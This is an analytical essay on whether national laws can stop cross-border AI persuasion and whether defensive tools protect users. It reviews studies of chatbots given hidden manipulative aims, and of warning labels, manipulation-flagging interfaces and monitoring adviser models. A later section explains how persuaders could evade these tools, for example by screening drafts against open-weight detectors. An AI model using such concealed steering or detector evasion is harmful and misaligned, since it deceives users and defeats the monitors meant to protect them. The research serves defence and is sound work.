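A swindler or propagandist abroad is safe from a country's penalties as long as they keep their money, staff and suppliers outside it. Few manage that completely, because they usually rely on an app store, phone network or bank to reach their chatbot's users. A national law can therefore disrupt much foreign persuasion if the regulator acts on the local companies that provide these services. It can do least about a foreign state that runs its own model.

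### Making rules, judging cases and enforcing judgments

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers: making rules, judging cases under them, and enforcing the judgments, for example by seizing money or arresting people. The internet has hardly weakened the first two. Goldsmith (1998) explained in *Against Cyberanarchy* that international law lets a country regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. In 1993, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers who had jointly refused to sell certain cover to American insurers, even though English law allowed their refusal.

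Courts have treated websites similarly. In 2000 the Wall Street Journal's website published a story suggesting that the Australian billionaire Joseph Gutnick had dealt with a money launderer. The publisher, Dow Jones, argued that its servers were in the United States, but Australia's High Court ruled that defamation happens where someone downloads the text. Dow Jones eventually paid AU$580,000. By the same reasoning, a Belgian court could hear a case about a chatbot that harmed someone in Belgium, even if the chatbot ran on a foreign server.

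Enforcement normally stops at the border. Goldsmith remarked that Tobago could pass a law claiming to bind the whole world, but its effect would depend on whom Tobago could force to obey. A country can seize the local assets of someone who lives abroad, or arrest that person if they visit. It can ask a foreign court to enforce its judgment, though courts often refuse when the judgment conflicts with their own country's policy. It can also request extradition, but treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both countries.

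That last condition could make a ban on AI persuasion hard to enforce abroad. Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, so a country can expect some help in catching people who commit it. But if only one country punishes people for using guilt and false urgency on voters, no other country has a duty to hand them over.

### The old argument about law on the internet

Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that territorial law did not fit the internet. A message could travel to another continent as easily as next door, and the sender often couldn't tell where the reader was. Officials could not inspect so much traffic at the border, and users could get around a filter by appearing to connect from elsewhere.

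Johnson and Post also thought it unfair to apply territorial law online. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed power over a foreign gambling site because people in Minnesota could open it. If that was enough, they wrote, Singapore and Iraq could regulate American websites too. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, where users and system operators would make the rules and governments would defer to them unless a vital local interest was at stake.

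Goldsmith replied that the people at both ends of a connection still live somewhere, and that online activity can hurt people who never agreed to an online community's rules. This is a good reply about elections, because a voter who has never opened a chatbot still has to live under the government its users elect. Goldsmith also thought a state could control much of what it couldn't punish. It could regulate the internet providers that carry foreign material, the banks that handle payments for it and the local people who use it. Some people would evade these measures, but the measures would still succeed if they made the activity difficult or expensive enough.

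Post (2002) answered in *Against Against Cyberanarchy* that traditional legal tools could not settle these conflicts. Rules that work when a few transactions cross borders may not work when nearly all do.

Events have mostly supported Goldsmith's view on enforcement. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007) summarises nine examples that Goldsmith and Tim Wu collected in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). In one, a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep French visitors away from auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo, which had assets in France, said it could do this only by removing the auctions everywhere, and then removed them. In another, a company tried to run a haven for other firms' data on Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea. The venture failed partly because nobody would cooperate with businesses based there.

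Kerr agreed that these examples refuted the idea of an internet beyond the law, but thought they were less useful for predicting when a particular law will work. That depends partly on how much compliance the law needs. A rule against dishonest fund sellers is worth having if it stops seven in ten, because each one stopped means fewer victims. But a rule meant to protect a close election could fail if even one influence operation in ten gets through.

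Burtell and Woodside applied the older doubt to AI, warning that few countries can shut out foreign traffic, with China a partial exception. Democracies do block particular websites, though, which requires far less than a national firewall. But neither method stops someone inside the country from running an open-weight model they have already downloaded, because its replies don't need to cross a border.

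### A multinational with offices in the EU

Suppose three operators each run a chatbot that poses as a neutral savings adviser for people in Belgium. The first is a multinational with an office in Brussels, and the second is an overseas firm with no staff or assets in the European Union. Both use the chatbot to sell a bad fund. The third is a foreign intelligence service that uses an open-weight model to tell savers that Belgian banks are about to collapse, hoping to start a panic. Assume the users' losses are large enough to meet the harm threshold in Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

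On paper, the Act covers companies that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign companies whose system produces output that people use in the EU. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators someone to contact. A firm that only builds a savings chatbot on such a model doesn't have to appoint one.

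The multinational is easy to identify because its name is on the product. A regulator can order it to hand over the chatbot's instructions, and large companies have trouble resisting such demands. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies went to court over the British communications regulator's requests for data on content moderation and lost because they had not shown that the burden was disproportionate. If the multinational refuses to pay a fine, the Belgian authorities can try to collect it from the company's bank accounts, so they would rarely need to block the chatbot.

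The main obstacle is political. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under a separate law on online platforms. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) notes that many American politicians regard British and European online safety laws as overreach. A regulator with full legal power over a multinational may still hesitate to use it if its government expects retaliation.

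European rules sometimes spread to other countries without any enforcement there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". A company that sells in many countries may follow the strictest large market's rules in all of them because separate versions would cost more. Yahoo did something similar when it removed the auctions of Nazi memorabilia for everyone.

Whether a national law on persuasive chatbots protects people in other countries depends on whether the company has to change the prompt or the training. A hidden sales target may be one sentence in a prompt, which the company can delete for users in Belgium and keep for users in Brazil. Software could already identify a visitor's country with up to 99% accuracy when Goldsmith and Wu wrote their book. But if a company had trained a model by rewarding it for changing people's minds, it would have to train and maintain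 a second model for Europe to keep using the first elsewhere. A rule about training is therefore more likely to protect people in other countries.

Companies can also respond by leaving a market. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 model did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that could interpret images. Since these were open-weight models, the licence could not keep the files out of Europe.

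### A firm with nothing in the EU

Britain has tried to enforce an internet law against companies like the second operator. The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on websites that British people use, wherever the owners are. It covers illegal content and children's access to pornography and other harmful material, but a regulator of AI persuasion would face many of the same obstacles.

The best-known case concerns 4chan, an American message board. About 1.4 million of its roughly 20 million monthly visitors are in Britain, according to Katten Muchin Rosenman's *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void And Will Make Excellent Hamster*. In April 2025 Britain's regulator, Ofcom, asked 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and got no answer. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) lists fines of £20,000 in October 2025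 and £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for the lack of age checks. With the maximum daily penalties, the total is £594,000. 4chan refused to pay the March fines, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, also sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C. In September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because Ofcom, as part of the British state, is immune to such suits. He wrote that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether Ofcom could collect the fines in the United States.

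His remarks on that question gave Ofcom little hope. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and they don't have to enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, quotes these passages approvingly in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that Ofcom might eventually have to accept that it could not recover money if foreign courts prevented it. Bills now before Congress would go further and let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

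Across all its fines, Ofcom had collected less than 2% of the money by October 2026. It had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million, and two providers had paid £135,000 between them, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Griffiths explained that Ofcom had started with small, risky services, most of them overseas, and expected larger companies to pay.

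But Ofcom's main aim is to change what the sites do. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the sites Ofcom fined have blocked British visitors, while three carry on as before. Ofcom (2026) announced that a pornography provider brought in age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000. Byrne says that about 200 American platforms have received orders from Ofcom and only four, all of them his clients, have refused. Some of the rest may have done very little, but the figure suggests that many foreign companies would rather deal with a regulator than defy it, even one that would struggle to collect fines from them.

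If a site won't comply, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment and advertising firms stop serving it, or to make internet providers block it. Griffiths wants Ofcom to be able to get such an order over an unpaid fine alone, or against a site that has shut out British users but could easily let them back in. Ofcom can't do either now. He also asked for clear authority to extend an order to copies of a blocked site without returning to court. Byrne wrote that 4chan had already accepted the risk of a block, which users could easily get around with a VPN, a service that disguises their location.

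The Belgian regulator would have as much trouble as Ofcom collecting a fine from the overseas fund seller, and perhaps more trouble finding out who owns it. Griffiths complains that some providers incorporate in places that require little information for the company register. But blocking should work better against the fund seller than against 4chan. People who use 4chan want to reach it, so some will use a VPN. The fund seller's victims were looking for neutral advice, and if the site doesn't load, most will look elsewhere. The seller can open another site under a new name, so orders that also cover copies would help.

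The fund seller also needs its customers' money, and Belgian banks can block the transfers. Customers who have already paid might sue for compensation. Many American states have adopted a uniform law under which their courts recognise foreign money judgments but not fines or other penalties. So if the seller keeps its money in one of those states, a judgment for a defrauded customer may be easier to enforce than a regulator's fine. The First Amendment gives the seller little protection if its sales claims were false.

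App stores give a regulator another way to act. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and by then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

### Calls that come in from abroad

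The United States has made its phone companies responsible for helping to stop illegal calls from abroad. A foreign call reaches the American network through a "gateway provider", the first American carrier to handle it. Under rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 2022, gateway providers must file a plan against illegal robocalls in a public database, take steps to know which foreign companies they deal with, and answer within 24 hours when investigators trace a call. They must also block traffic that the FCC identifies as illegal. Other American carriers must refuse calls from any gateway provider missing from the database.

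The FCC used its power over carriers against a group that sold car warranties through companies in several countries, including Panama. The group made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. In July 2022 the FCC ordered American carriers to stop carrying its traffic, and calls of this kind fell by 99%, according to the commission. The FCC fined the group almost $300 million a year later, when the calls had largely stopped. The FCC has an even worse record than Ofcom at collecting fines. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal found that the FCC had collected $6,790 of the $208 million in robocall fines it had imposed since 2015.

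Cutting off one group did not end robocalls. YouMail, a company that makes call-blocking software, estimates that Americans received about 50 billion in 2022 and 55 billion in 2023, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders. The FCC has continued to press carriers, and in August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 providers from the database.

These rules already apply to some AI persuasion. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that a voice generated by AI counts as an artificial voice, so most calls that use one need the recipient's consent. If a chatbot in another country phones Americans without their consent, the gateway provider can block the calls without finding out who runs the chatbot.

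Messages from a chatbot on a website or in a messaging app don't pass through anything like a phone gateway. Internet providers carry mostly encrypted traffic, so they can't tell whether a chatbot is giving savings advice. App stores, social networks and hosting companies can see more, but each covers only some of the ways a chatbot can reach a user.

### A foreign state with its own model

The foreign intelligence service in the Belgian example won't put its name on the chatbot, and because it runs an open-weight model, no model provider has a record of the conversations. Even if Belgian investigators identify the service, they have nobody to send an order to. The kind of immunity that protected Ofcom in Washington would normally also protect the service from a fine in Brussels.

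The AI Act may not apply to a hostile state's campaign to start a bank panic. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them, including systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. The exemption leaves European governments free to run their own defence, but its wording could arguably cover such a campaign too.

Prosecutors can charge foreign individuals and companies. In 2018 the United States charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff had posed as Americans on social media. One of the companies, Concord, sent lawyers to contest the case. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Concord in 2020, saying the company was using the case to obtain sensitive information while facing no real prospect of punishment.

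Blocking has a more immediate effect. In September 2024 the United States seized 32 web addresses that a Russian campaign called Doppelganger had used, some of them to imitate well-known news sites. The operators could register new addresses, but they lost whatever audience the old ones had gained.

AI companies can sometimes act where a court could not. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets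 published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators also used AI to write social media comments, but the comments attracted little attention.

OpenAI could ban the accounts using only its own terms of service and its view of its customers' activity. It did not need a judge to decide whether this was manipulation, which country's law applied or whether the operators had immunity. But losing an account is a mild penalty for an intelligence service, which can open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model. OpenAI also chose what to investigate and what to publish. A law could require model providers to look for such operations and warn the targeted countries, and a government could enforce it against companies on its own territory.

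The operations also relied on people. The research centre employed staff in a country with its own police and labour inspectors, and the fake journalists depended on editors who did not check their identities. Local authorities and publishers could therefore have stopped the operations, whichever model wrote the text.

### Scam compounds in South-East Asia

A criminal gang can be almost as hard to reach as a foreign state if the people who control the area where it operates protect it. Many of the scam compounds that use chatbots to befriend victims are in parts of Myanmar held by armed groups, or in Cambodia, where researchers and foreign governments have accused officials of shielding them. The victims' governments have laws against these scams, but the compounds survived for years because nobody with local power wanted to close them.

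China had more leverage than most countries. In late 2023, under Chinese pressure, authorities in northern Myanmar handed over members of the Ming family, who ran compounds near the Chinese border. A Chinese court sentenced 11 people from the family's network to death in September 2025. Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to several compounds across its border in February 2025, and armed groups there released thousands of workers in the following weeks. Some compounds switched to generators and satellite internet.

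In October 2025 the United States charged Chen Zhi, head of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds. It also moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin that it already controlled, and Britain froze his group's properties in London. Chen himself stayed out of custody until January 2026, when Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China. Prince Group has denied wrongdoing.

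These cases fit Goldsmith's account well, since assets within a government's reach and the local supply of power and internet access both made a difference. But pressure on one place has limits. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime warned in 2025 that crackdowns were pushing the industry into more remote areas and into Africa, the Pacific and Latin America. AI will probably make it easier to move, because an operation that uses chatbots has fewer workers to house.

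### What treaties can add

Police who want evidence from another country usually have to ask that country's authorities. Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, argue that cybercrime laws need built-in mechanisms for cross-border cooperation on both evidence and enforcement. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention created some of these mechanisms, but Russia and China never joined it.

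The UN General Assembly adopted a broader convention against cybercrime in December 2024. The European Union and more than 60 countries, including Russia and China, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it.

Its definition of online fraud covers deceiving someone about the facts through a computer system so that they lose property, if the deceiver acts dishonestly and for gain. The overseas fund seller would meet this definition if it lied about its returns. Countries that join must also help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A Belgian prosecutor could then ask for the seller's chat records and company accounts.

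The convention would not help against the foreign intelligence service, which wants to cause a bank panic rather than make money. It does not cover persuading voters either. Human rights groups fear that governments will use it to pursue critics abroad, since some states punish criticism with long prison sentences. A country may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the request is political, or if its own law allows the conduct. Those safeguards protect dissidents, but they would also let a country refuse to help enforce another country's ban on political persuasion.

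On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Persuasion is not one of its main subjects.

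The compact's provision on disclosing incidents could still be useful. If governments agreed that a large covert persuasion campaign counts as an incident, their AI companies could report it to the country concerned under a common procedure. The G20 includes Russia, China and the United States, but not Iran, so the compact could in principle bind the countries that have most of the leading AI companies. It is only a proposal, however, and a statement of principles would not require companies to report anything without national laws to enforce it.

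### An agreement among states that run influence operations

Many of the governments that would have to sign an agreement on AI persuasion, including democracies, secretly try to influence foreign publics themselves. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against a Chinese vaccine. Rivals may be unwilling to accept one another as licensed users, but Burtell and Woodside thought that a universal moratorium with real enforcement could avoid this problem because nobody would have a licence. However, inspectors could not count the copies of an open-weight model.

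Governments tried something similar with radio. In 1936 a League of Nations convention committed its members to stop broadcasts that incited people in other countries to disorder or made harmful claims that the broadcasters knew or should have known were false. Germany, Italy and Japan did not join, so the convention did not bind the states whose propaganda most worried the others.

A narrow agreement has a better chance. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Both governments could accept the terms because they could keep spying on each other for national security. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies for a while, although the decline had started before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

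An agreement on persuasion would also have to target something governments are willing to stop. A promise not to "manipulate" foreign publics would invite abuse. During the Cold War, Radio Free Europe broadcast from West Germany into communist countries, whose governments called it subversion. Today a government could use such a promise to demand that its neighbours silence exiled journalists. A rule against hiding a state's involvement would be clearer, but governments might find it too restrictive. It would have prohibited the CIA's secret funding of Radio Free Europe in its early years.

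The easiest promise for states to make would be not to use AI to tell another country's voters the wrong date, place or method of voting. Few governments would defend such deception in public, and investigators could check the messages against the official voting rules. States might then also promise not to impersonate another country's election officials, candidates or banks. This second promise would cover part of the Belgian bank panic if the chatbot posed as a bank's own adviser, but most propaganda would remain lawful.

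Someone would also have to establish who was responsible. Today much of the evidence comes from companies such as OpenAI, and Russia can dismiss it as the word of an American firm. A technical body with experts from several countries could examine the records if companies had to supply them. If the operators ran their own model, investigators would have only the messages, the accounts that spread them and whatever intelligence services chose to share. They might be able to show that a campaign was false and coordinated without proving who ordered it.

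The body would need to investigate campaigns by every signatory. An American company that found a covert Pentagon campaign on its systems would have to report it just as it would a Russian campaign. Governments could exempt national security, as the EU did in the AI Act, but the exemption would cover most state influence operations.

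## Whether defensive tools protect people

Defensive tools might help people resist persuasion even when it comes from a foreign intelligence service that no court can punish. Researchers have tested three main kinds: a warning that people read before a conversation, an interface that marks manipulative replies as they arrive, and a second AI model that privately advises the user. Each has weakened persuasion in experiments, often by about half. But the most effective tool relied on information that a dishonest persuader would never provide, and the people who most need help are probably the least likely to install any of these tools.

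### Warnings before the conversation

A warning is the easiest defensive tool to deploy because it doesn't require analyzing the conversation. Orchinik and Rand tested a short notice about language models in general. Participants read it before talking with a model that usually argued against their existing view, and it cut the shift in their political attitudes by 48.1%.

In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the AI would take. The general notice reduced the shift in opinion by 3.2 percentage points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If this holds up, a school or a phone company could usefully warn people about chatbots in general, without knowing what any particular chatbot is for.

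A plain "this is AI" label does much less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read policy arguments written by AI. Some were told that an AI model had written the argument, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no measurable difference to how far their opinions moved.

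The label also fails in live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people's opinions by 12.6 percentage points without any notice and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points.

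The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants knew this even without the label, and almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing one. Yet Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this kind of notice since August 2, 2026.

Providers can't always rely on a chatbot to say that it is a machine when someone asks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that models disclosed this less often when their operator gave them a longer description of a character to play. Explicitly instructing models from one company, Hume, to disclose it helped when questions were typed but made little difference when they were spoken.

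The two studies of political warnings made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether revealing the chatbot's aim helps. Orchinik and Rand added the aim to a notice that already warned of persuasion, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr added it to a label that didn't. In both, persuasion fell by about half once people knew that the AI might be trying to change their minds. An experiment that included both notices could show whether the exact aim matters.

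Some older research seems to favour AI labels, but it relies on how persuasive people say an argument is, which is a poor guide to its effect on them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to signals from users' bodies. Users rated it less persuasive after learning this, but the direction of their attitudes didn't clearly change. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the drop in ratings may partly reflect tiredness or boredom.

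Warnings worked less well in the one test that involved shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Of the people who used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot that promoted them. When the researchers warned chatbot users about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, a reduction that could be due to chance.

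This is discouraging for the fund seller's customers. One possible reason for the difference is that people often already have a view to defend when they discuss politics, while a shopper has no reason to resist a book that sounds good. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so people lost little by ignoring the label. A notice that a fund pays its adviser a hidden commission might deter more customers.

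### Marking manipulation as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes DISARM, an interface that comments on a conversation as it happens. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on everyday questions, such as how to manage their money. The AI had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing them towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and took a short tutorial.

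From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply classified it as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked on a reply saw the suspect phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be influencing them and the hidden motive behind it. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation, designed like a nutrition label.

Participants' beliefs moved 3.3 percentage points towards the hidden aim with DISARM, 78% less than the 15.3 points they moved without it. Only 4.6% of the messages participants sent challenged the AI's motives, and about 40% showed no resistance, so people can apparently discount bad advice without openly challenging the AI that gives it.

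The 78% is probably close to the best that such an interface could do, because DISARM displayed the tactic and motive that the persuading model had written down before each reply. A real manipulator would not disclose its plans. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was hardly better than chance, with scores between 0.01 and 0.11.

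*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool that reads only the text can still help. In the study, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them at set points by flattering them, favouring one brand over another, or claiming human memories. A separate open-weight model checked each of the chatbot's replies. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and a question appeared for the user to think about.

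People without the dog followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those who saw alerts they could dismiss followed 53.7%. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel that had a lower rating and a higher price than its neighbour. Half of the people without the dog chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dog. Each group had only 30 people, so these percentages represent 15 people and four.

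Those users saw an average of about 13 alerts in 28 replies, and about four of the alerts concerned replies that the researchers had meant to be harmless. A version that made people type an answer before they could continue did no better, and perhaps worse. The alerts also didn't teach people to recognise manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, although they could do so at any time.

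*The Hidden Puppet Master* measured belief change in 1,035 conversations and compared it with the scores from four automated methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion. The scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. A tool that looks for tactics could therefore flag clumsy flattery that nobody believes and miss the one reply that changes someone's mind.

### A second model that advises the user

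Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave users an AI adviser that read their whole conversation with another AI and sometimes sent them private notes, but could not block or alter anything. The 120 participants each made four decisions with the other AI's help: whom to hire, where to invest, how much access to give a coding assistant and which plan to pitch to a board. In two of the four, that AI had a hidden aim, which it achieved 65.4% of the time when the user had no adviser and 30.4% of the time when the user had one.

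The investment task closely resembles the case of the fund seller. An AI broker steered people towards a fund that paid it a high fee, and the adviser reduced the broker's success by 45 percentage points. In one conversation, the adviser told the user to stick to their own calculations after noting that the broker kept playing down expected returns. The adviser did worst on hiring, where the reduction was 19 points and could be due to chance. Discussing a candidate's weaknesses is a normal part of hiring, so steering is hard to distinguish from honest advice.

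The adviser also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision when the other AI was honest. In the investment task, for example, it sometimes treated an honest AI's focus on average returns as a sign of manipulation.

Whether the adviser is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. In every 100 manipulative conversations, it prevents about 35 bad decisions, and in every 100 honest ones it causes about nine. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the adviser does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If giving in to manipulation does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, one in 40 is enough. The adviser therefore makes more sense for a stranger's investment offer than for a request for a recipe.

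The adviser doesn't need to be as capable as the persuader. In the study with people, the adviser was an older and weaker model. Wachowiak and colleagues also compared advisers of different strengths in thousands of simulated conversations, where AI also played the user.

| Adviser in the simulation | Hidden aim succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak, no more capable than the simulated user | 13.5% |
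| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong, as capable as the persuader | 10.8% |

A small model on a person's own phone might therefore give useful protection from a much larger one. But the simulated users mostly followed the adviser's warnings more closely than real people did, so the simulation is better for comparing advisers than for predicting how many people an adviser would protect.

### The arithmetic of adoption

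These results describe people who had the tool. If a fraction *a* of the population uses the adviser model and every conversation goes as it did in the study, a manipulative AI succeeds in 65.4 − 35*a* per cent of cases. That is about 58% if 20% of people use the adviser, and about 37% if 80% do.

Even these figures may overstate the benefit, because careful people are likely to install protection first. If the 20% who install it would have given in only 45% of the time anyway, and the adviser cuts their risk by the same proportion as in the study, the overall rate of giving in falls to about 61%. People who trust chatbots have little reason to buy protection, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues found some evidence that they are also more vulnerable. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative recommendations and reported less awareness of manipulation. But the researchers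 measured trust after the conversations, so they can't say which caused which.

A persuader can also make up for a lower success rate by talking to more people. If 20% of people use defensive tools, the persuader needs 12% more conversations to win over as many people as before. If 80% use them, it needs 75% more. Each conversation costs a cent or two, so a swindler can easily afford either increase.

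The same people may also face repeated attempts. If five chatbots each tried once to manipulate a user who had an adviser, and the attempts were independent, the user would have an 84% chance of giving in at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts aren't independent: some people resist better than others, and people learn from experience. Still, a tool that stops half of all attempts protects people much less when attempts come daily than when they are rare.

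### How persuaders could get around the tools

None of the persuaders in these experiments had information about the defenses used against them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately withheld from the chatbot which notice a person had seen. A commercial chatbot could bring up the warning, agree that other AI systems are biased, and offer its sources.

A persuader could also become subtler. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told some of the chatbots to conceal that they were promoting anything. Users became about half as good at identifying the promoted books, but the share who chose one fell by a third, from 61.2% to 40.7%. A detector that forced persuaders to be this discreet would therefore protect some users even if it never caught a persuader. But users of the discreet chatbot still chose sponsored books at almost twice the rate of those using the search engine.

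Persuaders might avoid that loss by testing their messages against the detector first. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that people can use knowledge of how a detection system works to evade it. The classifier in AI Watchdog is an open-weight model, and the adviser in the study with people was an ordinary commercial model. A company that already drafts a dozen replies and sends the most persuasive could discard any draft the detector flags.

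Persuasion by true arguments may involve no tactic for a tool to detect. If the housing chatbot mentions only the cities where rents fell after a building boom, DISARM would have nothing to highlight. A warning still works in such cases. The chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested argued from facts and evidence, and the notice about the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. But such a notice may also weaken honest campaigns. An adviser model could supply the facts that the housing chatbot left out, but it would have to be right about rents, and it would also be doing some persuading.

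A browser extension can read a chatbot conversation on a website, but not a phone call or, in general, messages in another app. Privacy is another obstacle. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people described their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, so many would not want to send them to another company for checking. Running the guardian on the user's own device would largely solve this privacy problem, but AI Watchdog doesn't do so yet. The researchers hosted its classifier themselves, partly because many participants' computers could not have run it.

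### Harm from the guardian

A tool that makes people suspicious of everything could harm them more than manipulation does. The evidence on warnings is fairly reassuring. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, the notice lowered general trust in AI by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. In the DISARM experiment, trust fell after people learned that the chatbot had manipulated them, whether or not they had used the tool. Only the belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had used it.

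*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* warns that a defensive tool could become a "protective honeypot". Users may take its presence as a sign that it is safe to keep talking, when they would do better to leave. The experiment required participants to send at least seven messages, so it could not test whether the tags make people stay or leave. This question matters most for companion bots, where leaving may be the best protection but also the hardest to bring about.

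The guardian's maker may also have its own interests. A company that sells advertising inside its chatbot has little reason to supply an adviser that warns against the advertisements. For this reason, Poonsiriwong and colleagues want the monitor to come from a third party, but a third party can also take money from sponsors. People in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues rated their trust in the adviser at 3.9 out of 5, although most had little experience of anything similar. A corrupt adviser would start with the same trust and read every conversation.

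The tools may also become less effective with repeated use. All of these studies measured the effect of one session or a few conversations on one occasion. People learn to click past browser warnings, and they will probably learn to ignore a tool that warns them 13 times in an afternoon.

### Whether more effort favours attack or defence

Persuasive AI and the tools that defend against it will both improve, and it would help to know which side will gain more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this question for ground invasions and for cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In its models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

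A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose a program has a fixed number of flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. A flaw is usable only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). When neither side tries hard and *p* is 0.1, this probability is 0.09. It rises to 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, then falls back to 0.09 when *p* is 0.9, because when both sides search thoroughly, the defender repairs almost everything the attacker finds.

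Manipulation doesn't fit this model well, because discovering a trick doesn't stop it from working on people. Suppose a known defence stops a share *e* of all attempts across the population, equal to its effectiveness multiplied by its adoption. The attacker's chance of success is then *p*(1 − *ep*). Unless *e* is above 0.5, that chance keeps rising as both sides invest more.

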